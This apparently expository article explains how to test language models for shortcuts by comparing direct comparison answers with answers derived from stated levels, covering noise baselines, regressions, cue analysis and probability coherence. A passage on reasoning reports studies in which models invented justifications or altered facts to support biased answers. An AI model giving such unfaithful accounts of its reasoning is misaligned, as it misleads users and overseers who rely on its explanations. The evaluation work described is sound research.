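| 212 finance professionals | DAX, one month ahead | 1.1 percentage points a month |

The professionals had 23 years of experience on average and could use any information they liked. The effect did not differ significantly between charts showing a gain over the past year and charts showing a loss, which conflicts with the 2005 result. Glaser, Iliewa and Weber suggest that real data, and in some cases the real names of the assets, may have affected the earlier answers. The unit affected answers in both sets of experiments, but a tester can't use them to predict the direction of the effect.

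Simple slips did not produce the effect. A person who forgets a minus sign turns a forecast loss into a gain, which would make return forecasts look too optimistic. So in the second experiment, the researchers first asked whether the asset would rise or fall. The effect remained when they dropped the 3.9 percent of answers whose number contradicted the stated direction. They also removed answers from six students who had replied in the wrong format, for example by giving a price around 100 when the question asked for a percentage. Both checks are worth using with language models. The effect was weaker among students who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Each additional correct answer out of seven reduced it by about a quarter in the first experiment and by more than half in the second.

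The differences can have consequences outside a questionnaire. In *Forecasting returns instead of prices exacerbates financial bubbles*, Hanaki, Hommes and colleagues (2023) set up experimental markets in which the average forecast of six people largely determined the next price. Prices were less stable when participants forecast returns rather than prices.

The charts showed the latest price as a number, so the students did not have to recall a starting level in either format. Their forecasts still differed between the formats by about two points a month. So if a tester asks a model for levels in dollars and for the change in percent, the difference in units could cause a gap even if the model did not skip a comparison.

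### Putting the questions to the model

Each question, including each of the two level questions, should go to the model in a separate session. In their June 2012 survey, Comerford and Soll put both level questions on one screen, so people could choose the second rating while looking at the first. A model with its first figure in context can likewise adjust the second to fit the trend it would have reported anyway.

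*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) offers a good procedure for the sessions. Jhang sent every question as an independent call, in shuffled order, without web search or other tools, and retried an unreadable reply at most once. With web search on, the test would partly measure what the model finds online. Shuffling matters because companies can change a hosted model without telling users. If a tester runs all the direct questions one week and all the level questions the next, an update in between could create a gap.

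The tester should ask every comparison in both orders ("the Danube or the Rhine" and "the Rhine or the Danube"), as Lehmann and colleagues did. A model that always picks the first name will then give contradictory answers, so the tester will not mistake this habit for an opinion about the rivers. For questions about change over time, one wording can put the earlier year first and another can put the later year first.

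Reversing the wording of a question can reveal a different bias. Lehmann and colleagues used six comparison wordings, three asking for the larger item and three for the smaller. The models tended to be less accurate when asked for the smaller item, although the difference was negligible in the largest Qwen model. Yes-or-no questions also need to be reversed because a model may favour one answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) uses 4,834 pairs of comparison questions. In each pair, the correct answer is yes to one question and no to the other, so a model that favours one answer will give it more than half the time. Such pairs can also reveal attribute substitution. For example, a model that in effect answers "Is this river long?" will say yes both when asked whether the Nile is longer than the Amazon and when asked the reverse.

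The size of the gap also depends on the form of the reply. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) asked models to judge short stories and varied which of two opposed terms the question named. This changed 27 percent of the judgments when the models had to choose a label, but only 8 percent when they answered in a sentence of their own.

There is no fixed number of wordings to use, but one is too few. Asking a question once in each of ten wordings reveals more about a model's uncertainty than asking it ten times in one wording, because repetition doesn't show how much the answer depends on the wording. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review of psychological research on language models, cites work in which trivial changes, such as new option labels, altered more than 70 percent of a model's answers in some cases. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models selected the 20 most important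 genes from the same data in response to two similar prompts. Some gave nearly the same list every time they saw one prompt, but their lists for the two prompts barely overlapped.

Repeating a prompt is also useless if the model always picks its most probable next word, a setting called greedy decoding. Atta-Duncan ran ten prompts twice with this setting on five systems. Four gave identical replies both times, and the fifth changed one answer, from 33.79 to 33.7925. To measure how much answers vary, the tester has to allow some randomness in the model's choice of words, vary the wording of the prompt, or both.

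A tester can ask the model for several estimates instead of one, but Jhang found that also asking for a weight for each can do harm. Compared with asking for the estimates alone, it increased the average error on probability problems by 2.75 percentage points, and the effect of describing the same facts positively rather than negatively by 3.88 points. When Jhang took one set of replies and averaged the estimates with and without the weights, the results differed by less than 0.1 point. Almost all of the harm therefore came from asking for the weights rather than from using them in the average, so a tester who asks for weights in one format should also ask for them in the other.

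The tester must also decide whether to let the model reason before it answers. A model that reasons can answer the direct question by writing down both levels and subtracting them. Its direct answer is then also derived, so a small gap shows only that the model can do the subtraction. To get a direct answer without this calculation, the tester should turn reasoning off, or as low as it will go, and ask for the answer alone. To find out what users will see, the tester should keep the reasoning setting that users have. It is best to run both tests, each with the same setting for levels and direct answers. Lehmann and colleagues found that reasoning made the two formats agree more often, though far from always.

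Finally, the rules a program uses to extract answers from the replies can create or hide gaps. When a reply contained several numbers, Lehmann and colleagues kept the one closest to the truth, because models often mentioned a year as well as a population. Using the correct answer to choose the model's answer makes the levels look more accurate than they are. They also asked for each level in three wordings and kept the reply to which the model assigned the highest probability, but they didn't select among direct answers this way. A fairer method is to ask for one number on the last line and take the median across wordings.

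Atta-Duncan's program initially rejected numbers in scientific notation, such as 8.23 × 10³, so many correct answers counted as failures. In Lehmann and colleagues' study, one model gave no usable number 11 percent of the time on average, and almost half the time for one kind of quantity. If the tester drops those items, the remaining ones may be those the model knows best.

### Three measures

The simplest measure is the *rate of agreement in direction*, the share of items for which the direct and derived answers point the same way. Lehmann and colleagues call it internal consistency. The tester should decide in advance how to treat ties, since giving the same figure for both levels only weakly contradicts a direct answer of "slightly higher". Reporting ties separately is the safest option.

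Measuring the *size of the gap* requires a numerical direct answer, such as "up by 4 points". The average gap shows whether direct answers are too high or too low overall, but positive and negative gaps cancel out, so the tester should also report the average absolute gap. For quantities that range from thousands to billions, it is better to take logarithms of the levels and ask for the change as a ratio, because otherwise the largest items will dominate the average.

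The *level effect* is again $c$, the coefficient on the average of the two levels in the regression from the surveys. Each data point is now an item rather than a person, so $c$ describes how one model treats many quantities, which must share a scale. If the direct question allows only "up" or "down", a logistic regression, which predicts the probability of "up", also works. The items should include many quantities that are high but falling and many that are low but rising, because substitution shows in those cases.

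### How much disagreement comes from noise

Two formats will sometimes disagree even if the model uses no shortcut in either. Suppose its estimates of the lengths of two rivers are 100 km apart on average, but each estimate varies from one reply to the next with a standard deviation of 100 km. The difference then has a standard deviation of $100\sqrt{2} \approx 141$ km, so its average of 100 km is only 0.71 standard deviations above zero. If the errors are normally distributed, the difference will fall below zero about 24 percent of the time, which puts the rivers in the wrong order.

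Now suppose that the direct answer is also wrong 24 percent of the time, independently of the levels. The formats disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability

$$2 \times 0.24 \times 0.76 \approx 0.36.$$

More than a third of the trials would show a contradiction even if the model used no shortcut. That share falls quickly as the rivers get further apart.

| Average difference between the estimates | Wrong order in one format | Disagreement between two independent formats |
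|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 50% (no right order) | 50% |
| 50 km | 36% | 46% |
| 100 km | 24% | 36% |
| 200 km | 8% | 14% |
| 300 km | 2% | 3% |

In practice, the tester doesn't know these error rates but can estimate the baseline from repeated answers. For one pair of rivers, let $p$ be the share of direct answers that pick the Danube, and let $s$ be the share of derived answers that do. A randomly chosen direct answer and a randomly chosen derived answer disagree with probability $p(1-s) + s(1-p)$. Two direct answers disagree with each other with probability $2p(1-p)$, and two derived answers with probability $2s(1-s)$. The average of these last two is the baseline, and subtracting it leaves

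$$p(1-s) + s(1-p) - \big[\,p(1-p) + s(1-s)\,\big] = (p-s)^2.$$

If the model picks the Danube 76 percent of the time in both formats, its answers differ between formats in 36.5 percent of trials. Two answers in the same format differ equally often, so the excess is zero. If the model picks the Danube only 20 percent of the time when answering directly, but still 76 percent of the time in the other format, its answers differ between formats in 65.6 percent of trials. The baseline, which is the average rate of disagreement between two answers in the same format, is 34.2 percent. The excess is 31.4 percentage points, which is the square of 0.56, the difference between the two shares.

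The repeats should use different wordings so that the baseline includes the effects of wording. Comparisons within a format should never pair a reply with itself, because that would make the baseline too low.

A small excess can be harmless, because derived answers may be less steady than direct ones. If a model picks the Danube in 90 percent of direct answers and 76 percent of derived answers, the excess is about 2 percent, even though the model usually picks the same river in both formats. Reversals, where a model usually picks the Danube in one format and the Rhine in the other, are much harder to explain by noise, so they deserve the closest look.

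### When a level effect is false

As in the surveys, noise in the derived change can create a level effect without any substitution if high levels tend to go with rises. The size of the false effect is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose that direct answers equal the model's true estimate of the change, with no level effect at all. Measure the true change and the level in units that give each a variance of 1, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between them. Let $v$ be the variance of the error in the derived change, and assume that this error is unrelated to the level and that the tester has measured the level accurately. In a large sample, the regression will give

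$$c = \frac{v\rho}{1 + v - \rho^2}.$$

With $\rho = 0.5$ and an error as variable as the change ($v = 1$), $c$ comes out at 0.29, although its true value is 0. If the tester averages ten independent replies per level, $v$ falls to 0.1 and $c$ to 0.06. If $\rho$ is zero, there is no false effect, however noisy the levels are. If high levels tend to go with falls, $\rho$ is negative and the noise can hide a real level effect.

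Such correlations are common. A city of ten million usually gains more people in a year than a town of ten thousand, so level and change are correlated unless the tester uses ratios. Scales with end points also create correlations. Epstein (2025) observes in *The Geometry of Belief Change* that a starting answer away from the middle of a scale has more room to move in one direction than in the other. An approval rating of 95 percent can rise by only 5 points but can fall by 95. This is one reason to put the average of the two levels in the regression instead of the starting level. If the average is 95, the rating can have moved at most from 90 to 100 or from 100 to 90, so it had equal room in both directions.

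The first check is to calculate the correlation between level and derived change. A survey researcher has to accept whatever correlation the respondents produce, but someone testing a model can choose items so that high and low levels rise equally often and by similar amounts. Another check is to collect more replies per level and run the regression again. As the levels become more precise, a false effect shrinks towards zero, while a real one remains. If collecting more replies isn't practical, the tester can split the existing ones into two halves, use the levels from one half to predict the levels and changes from the other, then run the regression on the predictions. Economists call this an instrumental-variables estimate, and it works because the errors in one half are unrelated to those in the other.

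### A worked example with invented data

All the figures in this example are invented. A tester asks a model about 12 percentages in different countries: the share of land covered by forest, the approval rating of the national leader, and the share of students who pass their final school exams. For each one, the tester asks for the level in 2015, the level in 2025, and the change in percentage points. Each entry is the average of nine replies, each to a different wording of the question, rounded to a whole number.

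| Item | 2015 | 2025 | Derived answer | Direct answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, country A | 20 | 24 | +4 | +4 | 0 |
| Forest, country B | 24 | 20 | −4 | −3 | +1 |
| Forest, country C | 70 | 74 | +4 | +5 | +1 |
| Forest, country D | 74 | 70 | −4 | −5 | −1 |
| Approval, country E | 28 | 32 | +4 | −5 | −9 |
| Approval, country F | 32 | 28 | −4 | −9 | −5 |
| Approval, country G | 62 | 66 | +4 | +9 | +5 |
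| Approval, country H | 66 | 62 | −4 | +4 | +8 |
| Exam passes, country I | 40 | 44 | +4 | −1 | −5 |
| Exam passes, country J | 44 | 40 | −4 | −10 | −6 |
| Exam passes, country K | 80 | 84 | +4 | −2 | −6 |
| Exam passes, country L | 84 | 80 | −4 | −8 | −4 |

The tester first estimates how much of a gap could be noise. Suppose that replies to the same question have a standard deviation of 3 points across the nine wordings. An average of nine replies then has a standard error of $3/\sqrt{9} = 1$ point. A gap combines three such averages (two levels and a direct answer), so its standard error is $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.7$ points, and a gap of more than about 3.5 points is unlikely to be noise. All the gaps except the forest ones are that large. If the tester had asked each question only once, noise alone would have made the two formats disagree about direction on roughly 23 percent of items, even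 for a model that compared perfectly.

Next come the three measures, topic by topic.

| Topic | Agreement in direction | Average gap | Average size of gap, ignoring sign | Level effect $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover | 4 of 4 | +0.25 | 0.75 | −0.01 |
| Approval ratings | 2 of 4 | −0.25 | 6.75 | 0.40 |
| Exam passes | 2 of 4 | −5.25 | 5.25 | 0.01 |

Within each topic, high and low levels rise and fall equally often and by the same amount, so level and change are uncorrelated. Measurement error is therefore unlikely to be the source of the 0.40.

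The model's answers about forests show no sign that it skipped the comparison. Its direct answers about approval ratings follow the rating's level rather than its change. It reports a fall for the unpopular leader whose rating rose and a rise for the popular leader whose rating fell. In the regression for this topic, the later rating has a weight of +0.76 and the earlier one has a weight of −0.36, about half as large. Attribute substitution would produce this pattern. The average gap does not show it because gaps in opposite directions cancel out.

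The direct answers on exams are about 5 points lower than the levels imply, whether the pass rate is high or low. If the model were substituting the level for the change, the gap would vary with the pass rate. The model may have picked up a common complaint that schools are getting worse, or its level figures may be wrong. The tester would need other questions to find out.

Four items per topic are too few for a reliable test, since one odd item could change the result. But pooling the topics to get a larger sample would not have helped here. A regression on all 12 items gives a level effect of only 0.04, and a tester who stopped there would have concluded that the model rarely confuses a level with a change.

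## Finding which shortcut the model used

When a model's direct answer disagrees with the levels it stated, the disagreement alone doesn't show what the answer was based on. Suppose a model names the shorter of two rivers as the longer. It may have chosen the more famous river or the one the question mentioned first, and a single answer can't show which. The tester has to list the likely shortcuts and then ask about pairs for which they lead to different answers.

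Lehmann and colleagues did this with their comparisons of rivers and nine other kinds of thing. They took the true values from Wikidata, a free database linked to Wikipedia. For most of the ten attributes they used about 1,000 items, chosen because people often view pages about them. They paired each item with one partner from the lower half of the range and one from the upper half, so the pairs included both near ties and large differences. Each model answered 12 direct prompts per pair, which covered every wording in both orders. The ten models came from the Llama, OLMo, Qwen and Mistral families and had 1 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training). All date from 2025 or earlier and are small by today's standards.

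### Models that rank better by their own numbers

The study measures internal consistency, which is how often the direct and derived answers agree in direction, and two kinds of accuracy. *Pairwise accuracy* is the share of direct answers that are correct. *Numerical accuracy* is the share of derived answers that are correct. A derived answer is correct if the model's numbers are in the right order, even if the numbers themselves are wrong.

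Numerical accuracy was consistently and substantially higher than pairwise accuracy, so the models would have done better if they had stated two numbers and someone else had compared them. When asked to compare directly, the smallest models did barely better than chance. Larger models were better at direct comparison, but their numerical accuracy was not always higher. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B had higher numerical accuracy than some much bigger models that did better at direct comparison, so better knowledge can't explain the bigger models' advantage.

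The advantage of the derived format is probably smaller than it looks, because the rules for reading the levels favored figures close to the truth. Order of mention also affects only the direct format, because each derived question asks about the length of a single river. A model that always picks the river named first will get exactly half of the direct questions right, since every pair appears in both orders.

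### Separating fame, order and word association

Lehmann and colleagues tested three cues: an item's fame, which item the prompt named first, and word association. They measured fame by page views. For word association, they used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words that appear in similar contexts. They checked whether the embedding of an item's name was closer to those of words like "longest" or "shortest". By this measure, the Mystic River (113 km) seems longer than the Bega River (256 km).

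It is hard to tell whether a model is relying on fame or knowledge, because the more famous item is often the right answer. The more famous river is the longer one in 61 percent of the pairs, and the more famous country has more people in 68 percent. Chemical elements are an exception. The more famous element has the higher atomic number in only 24 percent of pairs, since the familiar elements are light ones such as carbon and oxygen.

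To separate the cues, the researchers described each comparison by four yes-or-no features: whether fame pointed to the larger item, whether word association did, whether the larger item came first, and whether the model's own numbers put the pair in the right order. They then kept the same number of comparisons from each of the 16 possible combinations. In this balanced set, the other three features are distributed the same way whether or not fame points to the larger item, so they can't explain a difference in accuracy between those two halves. Balancing cut the sample from about 4,700 comparisons of countries per model to fewer than 300 for every model and fewer than 100 for most.

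The researchers then calculated a risk ratio for each feature:

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{\text{accuracy when the feature is present}}{\text{accuracy when it is absent}}.$$

A ratio of 1 means that the feature made no difference.

| Feature | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
| Order of mention | The strongest cue in every model, close to 2 in Qwen3-1.7B |
| Fame | About 1.1 to 1.25 |
| Word association | About 1.05 to 1.15 |
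| Model's own numbers are right | Higher in larger models, up to about 1.5 |

A ratio of 2 could mean that a model is right 67 percent of the time when the larger item is in the position the model chooses more often, and 33 percent of the time when it's in the other position. In most of the small and medium-sized models, order mattered more than whether the model's own numbers were right. The ratios can't be compared between models because they depend on each model's starting accuracy. A gain of 10 percentage points produces a ratio of 1.25 for a model that starts at 40 percent, but 1.125 for one that starts at 80 percent.

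The evidence on order is also the most reliable, because a tester can swap two names and leave the rest of the question unchanged. A tester can't change how famous a river is, and famous rivers may differ from obscure ones in ways that nobody measured. Balancing corrects only for the features the researchers recorded. They calculated that a hidden factor could account for the effects of fame and word association if it had only a modest link, a risk ratio of roughly 1.1 to 1.6, with both the cue and correct answers.

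Half of the wordings asked for the smaller item, which helps distinguish two explanations of the fame effect. When asked for the larger item, a model that simply named the more famous one would do better on pairs where the more famous item was also larger than on other pairs. When asked for the smaller item, it would do worse on those pairs. These effects would roughly cancel across all the wordings, giving a ratio near 1. Ratios above 1 suggest that the models treated fame as a sign of size, as attribute substitution predicts.

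### Predicting answers from the cues alone

Several cues can influence one answer, so Lehmann and colleagues also combined fame, word association and a constant preference for one position in a logistic regression that predicts which item a model will pick. Its inputs do not include the true values or the model's numbers. The researchers fitted it separately for each model, attribute and wording, and tested it on comparisons not used in the fitting.

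For the smallest models, this predictor matched the direct answers more often than the models' own numbers did. For the larger models, the predictor matched nearly as often as the numbers. The predictor's average match rate ranged from 59 percent of choices (Llama3-1B) to 70 percent (OLMo2-7B).

These percentages are hard to interpret without a benchmark. The more famous river is longer in 61 percent of pairs, so a predictor that uses only fame would match 61 percent of the choices of a model that always compared correctly and never used fame. The table shows this benchmark beside the results for two of the models. For chemical elements the benchmark is 76 percent, because the predictor can learn that the less famous element usually has the higher atomic number.

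| Attribute | Fame alone, if every answer were correct | All cues, OLMo2-7B | All cues, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic number | 76% | 72% | 75% |
| Building height | 50% | 71% | 64% |
| City population | 63% | 75% | 68% |
| Country population | 68% | 81% | 70% |
| Mountain height | 56% | 65% | 64% |
| Social media followers | 58% | 80% | 60% |
| Pepper heat | 61% | 63% | 57% |
| River length | 61% | 67% | 65% |
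| Stadium capacity | 65% | 62% | 69% |
| University enrollment | 61% | 62% | 62% |
| Average | 62% | 70% | 65% |

We would expect most of the predictor's success with Qwen3-32B even if the model compared properly, although buildings are a clear exception. By contrast, OLMo2-7B's answers about social media followers match the cues 80 percent of the time, whereas correct answers would match them only 58 percent.

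### Sorting the answers one by one

The model's own numbers and the cue predictor each point to one of the two items, not necessarily the same one. The direct answer can therefore fall into one of four groups: it matches both, only the numbers, only the cue predictor, or neither.

| | Direct answer matches the model's numbers | Direct answer contradicts them |
|---|---|---|
| Cues and numbers favor the same item | Either could explain it | Neither explains it |
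| Cues and numbers favor different items | The numbers explain it | The cues explain it |

One of the study's examples compares two rivers, the Breg (49 km) and the Krka (73 km). When asked for each length separately, Qwen3-32B gave 120 km for the Breg and 76 km for the Krka, so the derived answer is that the Krka is shorter. When asked which is shorter and allowed to reason first, the model chose the Breg. This contradicts the lengths it gave, so the answer goes in the right-hand column. The Krka is known for its waterfalls and national park, so a guess based on fame would be that the Breg is shorter. Unless order of mention outweighed fame in the predictor, the answer belongs in the bottom right cell, where the cues explain it.

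The model's written reasoning also suggests this. The model wrote that the Krka was about 70 km long and the Breg perhaps 30 km, then that it might have swapped the two, and then that a river famous for its waterfalls would plausibly be long. The Breg is shorter, so the shortcut led to the right answer here even though the lengths the model stated separately implied the wrong one.

When the cues and the numbers favored different items, the smaller models more often followed the cues and the larger ones more often followed the numbers. Answers that neither could explain were rare. This pattern is evidence against pure noise, because a model that departed from its numbers at random would do so just as often when the cues agreed with them. Many of the smallest Llama model's answers fitted neither explanation, however, so noise may account for much of its behavior.

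Answers that only the cues could explain were also much less accurate. This result mostly repeats the earlier finding that the model's numbers were the better guide, because with two options, an answer that contradicts those numbers must be wrong whenever they are in the right order.

Either the numbers or the cues could explain many of the answers. To tell which, Lehmann and colleagues asked the same questions again with the two names swapped. In almost every model, about 30 percent of the answers followed the numbers, since the model kept its choice even though the predictor now favored the other item. About half of the larger models' answers remained ambiguous, because swapping the names does not change which item is more famous. Small and medium-sized models often changed their answer when the order changed, OLMo2-7B most of all. Those answers had originally agreed with the models' own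 numbers, so testing only one order would have shown no gap and left the shortcut undetected.

### When models fell back on shortcuts

The larger models used shortcuts selectively. When the cues and the numbers conflicted, these models tended to follow their numbers if the two figures were far apart, close to the truth and stable across wordings, and to follow the cues if the figures were inaccurate or varied between wordings. The smallest models showed almost none of this pattern. Lehmann and colleagues measured the contrast with Cohen's $d$, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group. For the distance between a model's two figures, $d$ was about 0.04 in the 1-billion-parameter models and about 0.79 in the 32-billion ones.

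Using a shortcut can be sensible when the model's length estimates are poor. In the earlier example of noise, the difference between two estimated river lengths had a standard deviation of about 141 km. With that much noise, two estimates 40 km apart put the rivers in the right order about 61 percent of the time. Fame is right equally often, so it would be the better guide when the estimates are closer than that. This comparison uses fame's accuracy over the whole set, which is probably higher than its accuracy for rivers of similar length.

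Lehmann and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at choosing between two strategies. But the same pattern could come from a model that always compared its estimates, with some noise, since it would also contradict its stated numbers most often when they were close together or unstable. The strong order effects show that noise is not the only cause of the contradictions, but the values of $d$ don't distinguish between the two explanations.

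Models can fail at a comparison even when the prompt contains both numbers and they have nothing to recall. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked models which of two numbers was larger when one was in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were right only 50 to 70 percent of the time. Two of them, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, almost always named the second number. Yet a simple classifier trained on each model's internal activity could tell which number was larger with more than 90 percent accuracy. The models therefore contained the information needed to answer correctly, although the classifier's success doesn't show that they use it when they answer. Further training on such comparisons raised the models' average accuracy from 57 to 92 percent.

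### Reasoning before answering

Lehmann and colleagues let the three Qwen models reason in writing before making each comparison. Pairwise accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points, and internal consistency rose by almost as much. In the balanced set, the effects of fame, order and word association became negligible in the two larger models, but order still strongly influenced the smallest. None of the three models was almost always consistent, even with reasoning.

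This is partly because the researchers had collected the levels without having the models reason. The models sometimes recalled different numbers when they reasoned, as in these two pairs.

| Item | Stated separately | Recalled while reasoning | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Davis | 2,160 m | 1,482 m | 979 m |
| Grand Colombier | 1,686 m | 1,547 m | 1,534 m |
| Dragon's Breath pepper | 1.0 million | about 2.5 million | 2.48 million |
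| Trinidad Scorpion Butch T pepper | 1.4 million | about 1.4 million | 1.46 million |

The peppers' figures are in Scoville heat units. In both cases the model compared the numbers it had recalled and named the right item, but the levels it had stated separately implied the opposite. The disagreement came from the level answers, not from a skipped comparison.

Other replies were less reassuring. Some models seemed to settle on an answer before recalling any numbers and then produced figures that supported it. Some skipped the reasoning, and some ran out of space before answering.

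*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* documents the same kind of justification in 15 more capable models, using reversed yes-or-no questions. It counts a pair of questions only if the model's accuracy on the two differs by at least 50 percentage points and the error fits a general lean towards yes or no on questions of that kind. The rate of such pairs was 13.49 percent for GPT-4o-mini, 7.42 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.14 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget. The researchers estimate that about 2 percent of the question pairs remained ambiguous, so small differences among the best models mean little.

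For example, when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always answered no because the two are in different hemispheres. It also answered no to the reverse question 126 times out of 200, in one case on the grounds that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. In other cases a model changed the facts instead of the argument, for instance by giving one film two different release dates. Among models with at least 30 flagged pairs, typically about half of the pairs involved altered facts with no change of argument. Levels taken from the written reasoning would therefore usually agree with the direct answer, and the tester would miss the gap.

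More reasoning does not reliably remove a bias. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a slightly higher rate of bias with a budget of 64,000 tokens than with 1,024, because it declined to answer less often and invented reasons more often. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) varied the reasoning budget for seven models on tests for cognitive biases and found, across 12,350 replies, that no model's biases reliably shrank with longer reasoning. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested four models with 8 to 9 billion parameters on economic choices. Reasoning before answering greatly increased the preference for one position in three of them and reversed its direction in the fourth. These tasks ask for judgments and preferences, so there are often no two facts to look up and subtract, which may be why reasoning helped more with Lehmann and colleagues' factual comparisons.

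### How the shortcuts develop in training

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tracks similar shortcuts through training. The researchers asked models, for example, whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil has about 15 times the area, but the training text mentions France about three times as often. At each stage of training, the researchers fitted a regression that predicted a model's choices from how often it had seen each name, the order of the names in the question, and the true values. They then checked which of these predictors, when removed, worsened the regression most.

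In one experiment, small models with 163 million parameters learned from ordinary text mixed with sentences that stated correct comparisons. When comparison sentences made up 0.1 percent of the training data, the models first chose the name they had seen more often, then the name in a particular position, and only later the correct one. With 1 percent, they went straight from choosing by frequency to choosing correctly. With 0.01 percent or none, they never got past choosing by position.

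When the training text mentioned different countries more evenly, the early preference for frequent names weakened and the models learned sooner to compare countries. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between fame and errors, because the experiment changed the frequencies directly. However, choosing text with more even mentions also changes its topics, and such experiments were feasible only with very small models.

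The same order of phases appeared in the much larger OLMo-2 models, whose developers have published versions saved at many points in training. When asked to compare the areas of countries, the models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters never stopped choosing by position. The 13-billion model began to compare correctly after about a trillion tokens, and the 32-billion model after about 400 billion tokens. Lehmann and colleagues likewise found that the finished 7-billion model was especially prone to follow the order of mention.

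Early in training, the 32-billion-parameter model apparently just named whichever item had appeared most often in its training data, and the items' sizes had little to do with its choice. In the first saved version, frequency was the best predictor of its answers in 15 of 18 kinds of question, including 8 of the 9 that asked for the smaller item. Lehmann and colleagues' finished models, in contrast, seem to have used fame as evidence that something was large.

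### Evidence from newer and stronger models

No published study appears to have repeated the full two-format comparison on the strongest models of 2026, but several results suggest that these models should do better. To compare two rivers without writing anything down, a model has to recall two facts and combine them. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* tests a related skill, also without written reasoning, using questions that chain facts, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 percent of the two-step questions correctly and Claude Opus 4 answered 31 percent. Google and Anthropic have since released stronger models. In the mixed-notation test, Yuchi and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 was right 94 percent of the time, much more often than the small open models. It made mistakes more often when the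 numbers were close.

The evidence on whether answer order affects models' choices is mixed. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that shuffling the answer options in 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test made almost no difference to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 scored 98.8 percent with the original order and 98.7 percent with the shuffled one. Small models changed 25 to 30 percent of their answers, but about as many changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right, which suggests noise rather than a preference for one position. These questions were so easy for the leading models that a shortcut had little chance to affect the result.

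The order of the options affects harder judgments. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models chose between an original research design and a version with a methodological flaw. They often picked the original in one order but not in the other, and Claude Opus 4.6 was among the models with the most visible order effects. Yet in 92 percent of the cases where Opus 4.6 chose correctly in only one order, its explanation identified the flaw, so it had usually not just guessed. Some models, even when they chose correctly in both orders, reasoned longer and reported less confidence when the original came second. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites earlier work in which order mattered most when the options were close in quality. That would explain why the law test and the research designs gave such different results. It also means that a tester looking for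 order effects in a strong model should include many pairs that are close in quality.

The main recent evidence on fame as a shortcut comes from multiple-choice questions. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) kept each question and its correct answer fixed and varied how famous the wrong options were. Accuracy is more informative here than the correlation they emphasize, which is between being right and choosing a famous option. That correlation is strongly negative when all the wrong options are more famous than the right one, but even random guessing would make it negative in that condition, because every wrong choice is a more famous one.

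| Model | Correct answer is the least famous | Wrong options chosen at random | Correct answer is the most famous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 58.7% | 65.1% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.4% | 62.8% | 64.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 45.5% | 44.9% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0% | 41.0% | 41.8% |

The two stronger models scored about 9 points lower when the correct answer was the least famous option than when it was the most famous, while the small open models' scores hardly changed. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, scored 70.1 percent with random wrong options and 64.5 percent with famous ones. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that some famous wrong options are easy to rule out because they have little to do with the question, which could hide an effect in the small models.

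The researchers also tried to separate errors caused by an answer's fame from errors caused by ignorance. Five open models first answered the questions without seeing any options, and the researchers kept only the questions that each model got right. When the same models then chose from options where every wrong answer was more famous than the right one, they were correct only 52 percent of the time. The researchers do not report how the models did on the same questions with less famous wrong options, so some of the drop may come from the multiple-choice format rather than fame.

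## Checking whether a model's probabilities fit together

The two-format test works even on forecasts that a tester can't yet check, such as whether a stock will rise tomorrow, because it compares a model's answers with each other rather than with the facts. If a range of possible stock returns is split into two parts, the chance that the return lands in the whole range must equal the sum of the chances that it lands in each part. The direct answer is the model's probability for the whole range. The derived answer is the sum of its probabilities for the two parts, which the tester asks for in separate sessions.

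Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models about a stock's return on the next day, measured in standard deviations of its daily returns over the previous 60 trading days. In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. Adding the first two probabilities gives a derived answer of 0.7833 for the whole range, so the gap is 0.0334.

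A bettor could profit from this gap if the model had to buy and sell tickets at its stated probabilities, where a ticket pays 1 if its event happens and nothing otherwise. The bettor buys one ticket on each of the two parts, for 0.7833 in total, and sells the model a ticket on the whole range for 0.8167. If the return lands in the range, the bettor collects 1 on one of the parts and pays out 1 on the whole. If it lands outside, no ticket pays. The bettor keeps 0.0334 either way. Dividing by the three tickets traded gives a sure profit of about 0.011 per unit staked, called the *arbitrage profit*. No one trades with the model, and the profit only measures how badly its answers fit together.

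### De Finetti's theorem

In 1937 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti published a theorem that connects coherence to betting. When someone states probabilities for a finite set of events, some combination of bets priced at those probabilities is guaranteed to win if and only if the probabilities don't all fit one probability distribution. Philosophers call such a combination a Dutch book.

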